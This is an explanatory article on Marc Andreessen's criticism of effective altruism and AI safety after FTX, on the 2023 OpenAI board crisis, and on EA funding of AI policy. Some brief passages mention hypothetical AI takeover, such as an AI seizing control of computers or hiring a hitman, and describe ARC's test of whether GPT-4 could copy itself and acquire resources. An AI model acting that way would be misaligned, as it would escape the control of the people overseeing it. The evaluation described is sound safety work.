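# Marc Andreessen's attacks on effective altruism after FTX and the OpenAI board crisis

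## FTX and Andreessen's first case against the AI safety movement, November 2022 to October 2023

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the basis of Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Since 2023 he has been among the best-known opponents of the AI safety movement, which is made up of researchers, charities, funders and advocates who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. He thinks the movement's predictions are wrong and that people make them because of money and self-interest. The charge about money brought him into conflict with effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that finances much AI safety work.

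Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* quotes EA's adherents describing it as a research field and a practical community looking for the best ways to help others. Many of them give mainly to global health or animal welfare. One wing prioritizes AI, particularly existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The AI safety movement overlaps with this wing, but many people in the movement have no tie to EA.

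Andreessen has money at stake in how governments treat AI. The Information counted 18 AI startups that a16z had financed in 2022 and ten or more new ones in 2023, figures that TIME repeated. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the firm was also buying shares in OpenAI. Fortune (2023) noted that July that he sat on the board of Meta, which had begun to release its Llama language models to outside researchers. On a podcast he called bans on open-source AI "totally beyond the pale", because they would forbid people to write code and put it on the internet. Such a ban would hurt him both as a Meta director and as an investor in startups, though he may also sincerely believe the free-speech argument.

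### Bankman-Fried's money

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that investors had valued at $32 billion. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away, and EA organisations had held him up as an example. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later.

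Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety work through a charity and a share purchase. The charity was the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI), and Fortune (2022) gave a total of $160 million by 1 September. Much of this had nothing to do with AI. One of the larger awards, $10 million, went to a vaccine startup. The fund earmarked about $30 million for AI safety.

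The share purchase was far bigger. Bankman-Fried and his associates put $500 million into Anthropic, then a young AI laboratory with a stated focus on safety. The New York Times counted a little over $530 million that FTX had given or promised to more than 70 AI-related organisations, so the Anthropic stake made up about 94 per cent of the total. Most of the "FTX money in AI safety" was therefore an investment in a company that builds AI, which fits poorly with the idea of a donor paying people to attack the technology.

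The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the bankruptcy filing and warned that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and some recipients feared that the bankruptcy court would claw back money they had already received. Open Philanthropy, the largest EA-aligned funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), later recommended $753,162 to help some of the affected grantees change careers. The Anthropic shares kept their value, and the bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion.

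### What Andreessen said before the essay

a16z had no money in FTX. It was a large backer of Coinbase, a rival exchange, and that stake ruled out an investment, as Roberts (2022), in *Andreessen Horowitz dodged the FTX bullet. Was that skill or luck?*, explained. The firm was also the world's biggest crypto investor, so it had every reason to want the public to see FTX as one man's fraud and not as a verdict on crypto.

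Andreessen discussed FTX's collapse on 27 December 2022, in Moment of Zen's *E1 w/ Marc Andreessen on SBF/FTX, Twitter, and Open AI/Chat GPT* (2022). In the podcast's published outline, the heading of an early segment includes "FTX = Enron + Theranos", a comparison to the energy company that hid its debts and the blood-testing company whose machines did not work. The producers wrote the heading, and any of the four speakers may have coined the comparison. Later segments covered a possible redemption for Bankman-Fried and the best case for FTX as a business. The outline doesn't mention EA, although the conversation moved on to open and closed AI and government regulation. An outline can omit a passing remark, but the link between Bankman-Fried and AI safety was evidently not a theme.

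In early March 2023 Andreessen joined a live audio discussion on Twitter with the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement, named in parody of EA, that wants AI developed as fast as possible. A rough transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Andreessen objected to a "priestly class of intellectuals" in San Francisco or Oxford who would work out the best path for civilisation and impose it through the state. He called this "the communist impulse", and complained that ideas about existential risk were saturating the big AI companies. He also warned against governments that back ideologues, using the example of Lenin, an obscure pamphleteer until the German government financed him and sent him home in 1917.

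It was bayeslord, a pseudonymous e/acc founder, and not Andreessen who brought up Bankman-Fried, saying he embodied a "decision theoretic fallacy" at the heart of the movement. This is a better argument than guilt by association because it connects the fraud to the belief. If the reasoning that led Bankman-Fried to gamble with customers' money also leads people to worry about unlikely catastrophes, his ruin counts against both.

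EA writers denied that it was the same reasoning. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, a post on the movement's own forum, called the reported use of customers' money immoral and perhaps criminal. It also argued that the gamble made no sense in EA's terms, because a donor that rich should be cautious. Each further million does less good than the one before, and any foundation would struggle to spend $15 billion on the neglected causes Bankman-Fried cared about most. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, has since blamed the disaster on hubris, not on a calculation gone wrong. On either account, concern about AI does not depend on a willingness to gamble, since people who buy fire insurance are also guarding against an unlikely disaster.

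### "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen (2023) made his full argument on 6 June 2023 in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He first described public fear of AI as a moral panic, while granting that a panic does not prove the fear is unfounded. He then used a model from economics to explain who was feeding the panic.

The economist Bruce Yandle devised "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition, and politicians could please both groups while speaking only of morals. Andreessen retold the story using national Prohibition in the 1920s, then applied it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation produced "a cartel of government-blessed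 AI vendors", protected from startups and open-source rivals. The Baptists' moral arguments help the bootleggers get the rules they want. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

This is a reasonable warning about lawmaking. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked a Senate committee in May 2023 for a licensing agency for the most capable models, and licences favour companies that can afford lawyers. OpenAI also proposed to exempt smaller and open-source models, which weakens the charge but doesn't refute it. If the cartel had formed, a16z would have shared in its profits as a buyer of OpenAI stock. But Yandle's model is about how rules get passed and can't show whether the danger behind a rule is real. Andreessen concedes this when he writes that bootleggers use the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right".

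His only worked example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. They did grow, but that is weak evidence of capture. Several had already grown by taking over failing rivals in 2008, before the law existed. The Senate voted 61 to 33 against a proposal to break up the largest banks, so Dodd-Frank never contained the measure that Andreessen treats as its purpose. The act also subjected the biggest banks to stress tests and stricter capital rules, which they would be unlikely to seek if they were shaping the law for their own benefit. He could have made more of the small banks, for which the fixed cost of compliance is a heavier burden, a point that also applies to AI startups.

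#### The payment test

Andreessen then stretched the model by writing that a cynic would suspect some apparent Baptists of being bootleggers too. Anyone who draws a salary or grants "to foster AI panic", on this view, is "probably a Bootlegger". A few pages later he made the claim in his own voice, writing that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". "Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe.

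This departs from Yandle's model, in which the bootlegger profits from the rule. A safety researcher draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes anything. The researcher does have an interest in continued alarm, and that deserves some weight. Funders also tend to hire people who already take the danger seriously, so the number of worried safety professionals is poor evidence of what experts in general think. Neither point shows that the professionals are wrong, or that they would think otherwise without the salary.

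Andreessen attached links to his accusation. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed the link to Stanford University and found an account of a study by researchers already employed there. They had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern. Andreessen had described this as being paid to attack AI, which Jacobs called "a plain old lie". That is harsher than the evidence requires, but the link does not support Andreessen's accusation.

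If being paid makes someone's views suspect, a venture capitalist's views are suspect too. A researcher on a grant earns a wage, while a partner in a venture fund takes a share of the gains, which are likely to be larger under light regulation. Ben Thompson raised the problem that same month in his newsletter Stratechery, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He said he was wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they "talk their book", or promote what they own. Andreessen joked that Thompson's other guests were "pure as the driven snow". Asked later about the cynical reading of his essay, Andreessen answered that the technology industry has an obligation to explain what it is doing, a defense that a safety researcher could also give.

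Critics applied the same test to Andreessen. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, pointed out that a16z had been one of the biggest promoters of crypto and had found a new story once that market fell. This is a fair reason to check his forecasts carefully, but it is no better than his own argument for predicting what AI will do.

People who issued the warning without EA money are also a problem for the payment test. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and Andreessen's essay links to the news of his departure. It also links to an article that presents the mathematician Norbert Wiener as the original AI doomer. In 1960, about half a century before EA had a name, Wiener warned that machines might pursue purposes their makers did not really want.

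Andreessen has a different explanation for people who build AI and worry about it. He quotes John von Neumann's remark on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin", and advises readers to watch what such people do. That is decent advice about executives who warn of extinction while racing to build the next model, but Hinton had acted on his warning. In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen added that brilliant specialists often have terrible judgement about society, citing the nuclear physicists who opposed nuclear power. Thompson asked why the same did not apply to Andreessen, who built Netscape. Andreessen replied that he was only one voice among many, and that he was not the one forecasting doom.

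#### The cult comparison

Andreessen's last charge is that "AI risk" has become a cult. He places it in a line of Californian cults that includes the Peoples Temple and the Manson Family. He says it has attracted fringe characters, real industry experts and a good number of wealthy donors, "including, until recently, Sam Bankman-Fried". The passage does not name EA, but it links to a news story about the FTX collapse, AI safety research and EA. He then takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation that will change everything, and inserts AI terms in brackets to argue that AI risk fits it.

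This has some truth as sociology. Andreessen links to a former insider's painful account of life around two Bay Area organisations concerned with AI risk. But it fails as an argument about AI, because the template also fits many other views. Anyone who warned of nuclear war in 1960 expected a catastrophe that only drastic action could prevent. Andreessen expects a transformation too, since he calls AI possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created and foresees "a material utopia". He also writes that the position "is already calling for physical violence". His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had proposed that governments enforce an international ban on large training runs, by airstrike on a rogue data centre if necessary. Jacobs remarks in the margin that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical critic of AI.

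Bankman-Fried's donations add very little to Andreessen's case. His fraud reflects badly on the judgement of the people who took his money and praised him, but it cannot make the warnings about AI false. Those warnings were also much older than the Future Fund, which lasted nine months. They increased sharply in the spring of 2023, after his money vanished in November 2022, which is some evidence against the argument that his money had brought them more attention than they deserved. The evidence is imperfect because ChatGPT also appeared that November and other funders remained.

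a16z also relied on this distinction in its own business. The outline of the December podcast moves within minutes from FTX to a segment titled "DeFi/Web3 actually works", on the crypto technologies the firm had backed. A crypto investor who holds that a thieving exchange owner does not discredit the blockchain has accepted the principle that protects AI safety research from the same man.

### The reply about testable hypotheses

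Andreessen anticipates the objection, writing that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and promising to take the arguments on their merits. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says that because it did not evolve through a struggle for survival, it has no wants and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He then asks what the testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. He says he will question believers' motives, which he normally would not do, because he thinks they have no answer beyond "You can't prove it won't happen!" and because some of their demands are so extreme.

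This is his best defence, and it is partly right. A speaker's motives hardly matter when anyone can check the claim. When nobody can, listeners have to rely on the speaker's judgement, and they have reason to rely on it less if the speaker has a stake in the answer. But discounting that judgement only leaves them with less evidence about AI, and gives them no reason to think AI is safe.

Thompson turned the demand for a test back on Andreessen, asking what hypothesis lay behind his own view. Andreessen responded by asking whether today's systems were "seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth". When asked what would change his mind, he said an AI that one day began to do devious things it had decided on for itself, such as hiring a hitman to kill him. These tests give a positive result only once the harm is under way, but the people he was criticising wanted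 to know beforehand.

Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, but the premises behind the fear of it can be tested, as Andreessen tried to show with one of them in the same interview. Discussing the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that cares only about making paperclips, he said that anyone could disprove the idea of a brilliant AI incapable of moral reasoning by having a moral argument with a chatbot. But the worry is about what a system will pursue, and its ability to discuss ethics doesn't settle that. Thompson also noticed that Andreessen rejected the idea of a machine with vast intelligence and a trivial goal while separating intelligence from motivation himself, since the machine he described had vast intelligence and no drives at all.

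Researchers had begun running tests before the essay appeared. In March 2023 OpenAI published findings from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit safety group, which had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help and found that it could not. Andreessen would class these researchers as paid doomers, but they had framed a hypothesis about a dangerous ability, tested it and reported a reassuring result.

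### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In October 2023 Andreessen published a broader statement of his beliefs, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which has a section on enemies. He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people, and that a campaign of demoralisation had gone on for six decades under many names. His list of names begins with "existential risk" and also includes sustainability, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and de-growth, but not effective altruism. The list groups together people who agree on very little, since many who worry about AI favour economic growth and nuclear power. EA donors also cannot be responsible for a campaign that began in the 1960s.

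The manifesto also gives some reason to doubt the simplest charge against Andreessen, that he was only promoting his own investments. Roberts (2023) was struck that it never mentions crypto or blockchain, although a16z had launched a $4.5 billion crypto fund only the year before.

The manifesto's argument about AI relies less on motives than on the harm of delay. Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". People who favour caution have to answer this argument, because people do die when a medicine arrives ten years late. But those deaths settle the matter only for someone who already thinks the chance of catastrophe is near zero, and the manifesto gives no estimate of that chance.

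## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

A month after the manifesto appeared, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to EA, and within a day many in Silicon Valley had concluded that people who feared AI had tried to stop the most successful AI company. Altman was back in less than a week. The evidence about why the board acted took two years to come out, and most of it concerns his honesty with the board.

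### The firing and the return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research group. It soon needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment, with a cap on investors' returns. The non-profit's board kept control. Under its charter, OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that the directors could even halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion but had no seat on the board.

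By November 2023, the board had shrunk to six people after three directors left earlier in the year. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted the New York Times' reporting that the directors had been fighting for over a year, partly about who should fill the empty seats.

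On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman. In a statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said this hindered the board's ability to do its job. They gave no examples, even to the staff. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision came from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

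On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research division, and some 500 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned. Within hours about 700 of the 770 staff had signed, including Sutskever, who had posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The letter, quoted in Infonomena's *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been close to completing a share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, with large payouts for staff, and the firing had put it in doubt.

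Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, but according to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, the old board kept D'Angelo's seat, won a say in choosing new members and secured an independent investigation. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

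### The directors' ties to EA

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she became director of strategy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded from its start. McCauley sat on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of EA's central organisations. These connections were substantial, and reporters had good reason to mention them.

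The other two directors who voted against Altman had less clear ties to the movement. D'Angelo had worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. These business ties are little evidence of D'Angelo's view of AI. Sutskever was very worried about advanced AI but had no known role in EA. Toner and McCauley held two of the board's six votes, so they needed both men to remove Altman.

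EA's role in governing OpenAI dated to 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership, and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, to do more good than the money itself. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Toner, his former colleague, joined it that year.

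This grant is the best evidence for the claim that EA infiltrated OpenAI, because an EA funder got a role in running the laboratory in return for its money. But the arrangement was public and OpenAI agreed to it. The grant also helped pay for AI research when OpenAI was small, which would be a strange choice for anyone who wanted to stop the technology.

### Andreessen's posts and those of his allies

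*Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) quotes one post that Andreessen himself wrote that weekend, which read "E/acc!" and went up on Saturday afternoon. Andreessen was plainly cheering for one side, but he did not say who had fired Altman or why.

Andreessen also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, founder of the Michigan company General Fabrication. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt" and that everyone was now ready to exclude them from polite company. Andreessen probably agreed with the gist, since he had called AI risk a cult five months earlier. But the words were Parlmer's, and the passage Lichtenberg quotes does not name EA.

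Dodds's feature for The Independent, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, also lists the "E/acc!" post among the reactions to the firing. Neither journalist quotes a post in which Andreessen named EA, Toner or McCauley. Lichtenberg's headline calls him "furious" at the doomer movement, but one slogan and one repost are thin evidence for that. Lichtenberg's article came out on Sunday afternoon, before Shear's appointment and the staff letter, and Dodds quotes nothing further from Andreessen on the days that followed.

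Other people made the accusation against EA. An account called Beff Jezos replied to Parlmer, "This was always their plan", and then "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." It advised readers to choose directors friendly to e/acc over those inclined to EA. Forbes later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, an engineer and e/acc's leading figure. Lichtenberg does not report that Andreessen reposted this reply.

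Vinod Khosla made the same charge more respectably in an opinion piece for The Information. He blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication, which he thought could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title without naming her. Khosla told readers that he was OpenAI's first venture investor. Andreessen's firm had also bought OpenAI shares, so both men stood to lose money if the staff quit.

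David Sacks, another venture capitalist, objected instead to letting people with no money in a company control it, whether or not they were effective altruists. He wanted Altman to return, the board to consist of founders and investors with "skin in the game", and the non-profit to become an ordinary corporation. The post of his that Lichtenberg quotes does not mention EA.

The accelerationists' support for Altman was hard to reconcile with Andreessen's June 2023 essay. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency and signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. In Andreessen's model, this made him the obvious candidate for a bootlegger, someone who supports regulation because he would profit from it. Yet in November the supposed Baptists fired him and the accelerationists took his side. The model could still be right,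 since Baptists and bootleggers may want the same law while disliking each other, but it is hard to see how the OpenAI directors would have helped Altman build a cartel.

### How the EA explanation spread

The board's silence left room for speculation, and several facts made effective altruism an attractive explanation. Platformer reported that Sutskever defended the firing at a staff meeting as a way to keep OpenAI's AGI beneficial to everyone, which some employees took to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman, had said in September that if AI development was running at a speed of ten, he would aim for one or two. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks before the firing.

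Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, opened by noting the coincidence that two companies led by men named Sam had fallen into crisis in successive Novembers. He conceded that nobody could yet know how much EA had contributed to the second crisis, but he thought it would make the movement less popular anyway. He quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, who wrote that "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. "Decel" is an accelerationist insult for people who want to slow technology down.

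Others left out Armstrong's "if". Pirate Wires' *OpenAI, the Complete Story* called Toner "the decel queen of darkness" and moved straight from her conduct to an account of EA. The Free Press declared the e/accs in control after Altman's return and cited a source who said that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". The source's claim is hard to believe. Sutskever, who led work at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, signed the employees' letter threatening to quit. An employee could also want Altman back because he was a popular boss, or because of the share sale, without having any view on accelerationism.

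Some people in EA were also baffled that the directors would not explain themselves. In a discussion on the movement's forum, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, one participant guessed that the directors had felt out of their depth and had become more determined to keep quiet, perhaps on the advice of lawyers. Platformer wrote that their silence had made Altman the hero of the story, and that AI safety people now looked like "laughingstocks".

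### Evidence about the board's reasons

Lightcap had told staff on the Saturday that the company's safety practices were not the cause. The next evening, Shear posted that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job and that it had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Shear had reason to calm staff and investors, and the word "specific" leaves open the possibility that directors no longer trusted what Altman told them about safety. But a board that wanted to halt AI is unlikely to have supported its new chief executive in commercialising it.

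Over the following weeks, reporters described a dispute about Toner. In October she had co-written an academic paper that praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot and seemed to criticise OpenAI for stoking hype. Altman confronted her about it, then approached other directors one by one about replacing her. When the directors discussed these conversations with each other, some concluded that he had misrepresented their views to one another. According to the New York Times, he had falsely said that McCauley wanted Toner gone. A person familiar with Altman's side admitted to The New Yorker that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone.

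A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little role. The directors, this person said, feared that Altman was gathering power inside the company and escaping their supervision. The source may have wanted to make them look less like zealots, but this account matches the complaint in the board's original statement, which the board wrote before anyone had accused it of zealotry.

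EA was nevertheless a concern inside OpenAI before the firing. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage that a reader posted beneath Infonomena's essay, reported that Altman thought people "overly concerned with safety and influenced by effective altruism" had taken over the board. It also reported that, about two days before the vote, executives used an internal channel that Sutskever could read to discuss shedding the company's associations with EA. A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter recalled a similar warning from the investor Peter Thiel, who reportedly told Altman that half the company believed the EA story about AI.

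The accelerationists were right that OpenAI's leaders and its EA-linked directors were in conflict. But in this sequence of events, Altman moved first by trying to remove one of those directors, and how he did it helped turn the others against him.

#### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised investigation, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his firing. They ruled out concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances as the cause. They also found that the directors had acted within their powers, though Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

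On its face, this finding refutes the claim that the board was trying to slow AI down, though it deserves some skepticism because OpenAI never released the full report and had an incentive to assure customers that its products had not frightened its directors. *OpenAI The Board Expands*, a commentary published at the time, described the outcome as "finding no wrongdoing anywhere" and noted that Altman was firmly back in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of catastrophe from AI seriously, still held in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's conduct had merited dismissal.

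#### Toner's account

When she left the board, Toner said only that the decision had concerned its "ability to effectively supervise the company", according to Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board*. In a podcast interview in May 2024, she said that Altman had withheld information for years and had sometimes lied outright. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had come to the board with documents in October 2023 and described a toxic atmosphere under him.

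Toner was defending her own decision, and Taylor, responding for the new board, cited WilmerHale's findings. Toner's account does involve safety, because she says Altman misreported, among other things, how OpenAI checked its products for safety. A director of any philosophy would object to that, and objecting to it is quite different from deciding that the products should not exist.

#### Sutskever's memo and deposition

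The strongest evidence against the EA explanation came from Sutskever, who testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. Before the firing, Sutskever had written a memo of about 52 pages for the three outside directors. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Much of the supporting material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman.

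By this account, the case against Altman began with two senior technical leaders who had no known role in EA. There is also reason to doubt the case, because Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's accounts of incidents he had not witnessed, and had not checked them. He also thought that the board had rushed and that its members lacked experience.

Other parts of Sutskever's testimony support the accelerationists' case. He recalled that on the Saturday after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge, and that Toner had seemed the most supportive. Sutskever was unhappy with the idea, and the proposal soon failed. Anthropic's founders had connections to Open Philanthropy, so a suspicious reader could easily find this sinister. But the merger would have given OpenAI's models to another company that was building models as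 fast as its funding allowed.

He also confirmed the substance of a remark that had enraged the staff. When executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Pirate Wires had changed this to say that destroying the company would *fulfil* her mission, which makes a possible outcome sound like a goal. Few directors of an ordinary company would make even the milder statement.

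Arguments about the firing have since moved towards Altman's character. In 2026, The New Yorker returned to OpenAI's history in an 18,000-word article. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* described its subject as whether people could trust Altman.

EA probably mattered more to how the board behaved after firing Altman than to the vote to fire him. Sutskever would have brought the same complaints to three conventional directors, and boards do fire chief executives they believe are lying to them. But conventional directors would probably have given way once investors and staff revolted. Toner was prepared to let the company fail, and years of thinking about existential risk may have made that easier for her. OpenAI's charter also supported her position, because it required every director, whatever their views on effective altruism, to put humanity ahead of the company.

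## Linking effective altruist money to AI regulation, October 2023 to 2024

A month before the OpenAI firing, Politico began a series of articles on effective altruism's influence over AI policy in Washington. Andreessen's June essay had accused AI safety experts of taking money to spread alarm, but the links he gave for this were weak. Politico's reporter, Brendan Bordelon, found better evidence, tracing millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy to people who worked on AI in Congress, in federal agencies and at a think tank that helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. The payments are on record, though their effect on policy is mostly inferred.

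### Fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The first article was about fellows, specialists who spend a year or two in a lawmaker's office or a government agency while an outside organisation pays them. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits this. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI with three other senators, each of whom had one of these fellows.

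Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for licensing AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. This is the closest example in the series to the arrangement Andreessen describes, because OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing that May. But the fellow's job in Blumenthal's office is not evidence that the fellow wrote the plan, and Congress never passed it.

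The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that had opened the year before. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon wanted to supply policymakers, who tend to fall behind on new technology, with staff who understand it. Open Philanthropy had already funded a similar fellowship of its own, spending $2,869,940 on the 2022 group. Two of those 15 fellows worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies, and ten at think tanks and similar bodies. Some worked on biosecurity rather than AI.

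The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million in seed funding. This may be the same money that funded the 2022 fellowship, which cost nearly the same amount. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million from all donors between 2022 and 2024, so Good Ventures supplied about 40 per cent. More than half of the total came through donor-advised funds, which pass on gifts without naming the giver, so the true share from EA donors could be considerably higher.

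Horizon told its critics that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their views, that its donors and fellows span the ideological spectrum, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows may help write laws in which their funders have a stake.

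A donor who pays for AI specialists in a dozen offices will probably draw more attention to AI there, whatever the specialists believe and even without instructing them. It is much harder to show that a particular fellow shaped a particular law. Senator Jim Banks, for example, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no reply.

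### RAND and Biden's executive order

In December Politico reported on the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had advised the Biden White House on technology. Before that he had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Helen Toner worked. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, RAND received another $10.5 million in October, which Matheny divided among technology policy training, a research fund, RAND's graduate school and a centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy's records also list $13.5 million in other gifts for technology and security work, and $14 million for biosecurity.

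Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Earlier that month, Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had "informed" a key executive action due from the White House the following week. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements could all be true if his staff did the drafting.

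Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, added in a letter to Matheny (2024) that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. The official may have been recommending what the White House already planned, but given the overlap and the drafts, it's fair to conclude that RAND had real influence on the order.

The money is weaker evidence that Open Philanthropy influenced Biden's order. It made two gifts to RAND in 2023, the larger in the month Biden signed the order, so that gift can have paid for little of the work on it. Together the gifts were about a twentieth of RAND's annual income, which is more than $300 million and comes mostly from government. Cruz tried to connect the order to industry by calling Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. He was wrong,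 because most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

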